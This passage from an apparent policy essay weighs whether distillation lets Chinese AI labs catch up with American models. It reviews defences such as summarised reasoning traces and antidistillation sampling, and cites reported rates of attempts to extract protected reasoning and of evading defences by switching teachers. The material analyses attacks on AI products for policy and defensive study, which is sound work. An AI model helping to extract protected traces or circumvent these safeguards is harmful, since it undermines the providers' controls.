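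A more modest version of the claim, which Lambert attributes to the investor Kevin Xu, is that companies that depend on distillation never learn the techniques they would need to take an outright lead. Xu argues that cutting them off could therefore make them stronger in the long run. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 similarly warned that too much reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

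Distillation could also have the opposite effect and free Chinese companies to do more original research. CNAS points out that it uses American computing power to produce training data, which leaves Chinese companies with more of their own for other work. DeepSeek has published influential reinforcement-learning research and, according to its accusers, has also used distillation, so one company can do both.

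The best reason to expect trailing AI companies to stay behind may be that they have less computing power, which is a separate issue from distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that the companies with the most computing power have produced many of the most notable innovations, including modern language models and reasoning models, and finds no reason to expect companies with less to innovate faster. If that is right, Chinese companies would tend to stay behind with or without access to American models' outputs, and their lag would not be evidence that student models cannot surpass their teachers.

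### Defences as a partial test

American companies have started to restrict what distillers can collect. If distillation matters as much as US officials believe, this should slow the followers.

Most of the new defences protect reasoning traces, which are usually more useful for training than final answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic trained students on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%. How well the summaries protect against distillation depends on the student's score before training. If it started at 60%, summaries would still give it 58% of the gain from full traces, but if it started at 70%, they would give it only 17%.

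*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar difference on coding and defensive security tasks. Students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some defences that seem effective immediately after distillation fail once the student is trained with reinforcement learning, so more of it might erase the difference OpenAI found.

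Another approach leaves the outputs readable but makes them bad training data. In antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, the teacher favours tokens that would harm a student trained on them. It estimates the harm with the help of a substitute student and adjusts its probabilities roughly as follows:

p_adjusted(token) ∝ p_teacher(token) × exp(λ × estimated harm)

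where λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose a teacher would start its next step with "so" 60% of the time and "then" 40% of the time, and the estimated harm is 0 for "so" and 1 for "then". With λ at 1, it would choose "then" 64% of the time. Either word lets the teacher finish the problem, but over thousands of tokens such choices are meant to add up to a misleading lesson. If λ is too high, the teacher starts to choose tokens that spoil its own answers.

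Ma and colleagues avoid some of this problem by rewriting traces only after the teacher has reached its answer. The American agencies recommend subtly altering responses only for suspected distillers, which would spare most customers but could give worse answers to anyone wrongly suspected.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens. In OpenAI's own test, the success rate of attempts to extract protected reasoning fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If real attempts succeed at the same rates, a distiller would now need about 270 times as many requests to obtain the same number of reasoning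 traces.

The defences have drawbacks for both AI companies and their customers. 许 reports that Anthropic says it has turned away paid requests amounting to trillions of tokens, which suggests that it takes the threat seriously and is not only making a case for export controls. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need to see it, because a reasoning trace often gives the first sign that an automated system is going wrong.

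A 99% cut in data can reduce what a student learns by less than 99%. A reduction of 90 to 99% would leave between 1.5 million and 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. Not every exchange yields a useful trace, but even the lower figure is almost twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to train each of R1's students. Anthropic can also measure only the extraction it detects, so undetected distillation would make the reduction look larger than it was.

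Distillers can also switch teachers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu stopped trying to distil cybersecurity skills from Fable after its safeguards degraded the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Open-weight models offer a legal alternative. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects developers to keep moving towards open-weight teachers because the best ones are now so strong. A defence at one company may therefore only slightly lower the quality of the best available teacher.

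If access to American models is important, the gap should widen after these defences take effect, mainly in the skills that distillers targeted, such as programming and tool use. It should widen most for companies with few other sources of data. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a post on Xu's blog Interconnected, predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers and milder for large technology companies with data from their own products. If distillation is only a cheap substitute for other data, the gap should hardly change, but the followers' costs should rise.

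An earlier case counts against a large, lasting effect. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning traces when it introduced the model in September 2024, yet four months later DeepSeek released R1, which was trained mainly through reinforcement learning and scored similarly in mathematics. However, the American agencies say that DeepSeek was already targeting reasoning skills in American models in late 2024, so the case is not conclusive.

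The 2026 defences are too recent to judge. Anthropic announced its reduction in October, and developers may have trained the models they released by early December on data collected months earlier. The US government announced tighter limits on chip exports in November, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, a shortage of chips could be the reason. The gap also varies widely without any intervention. It has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, so a widening of two or three months would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary timing of releases.
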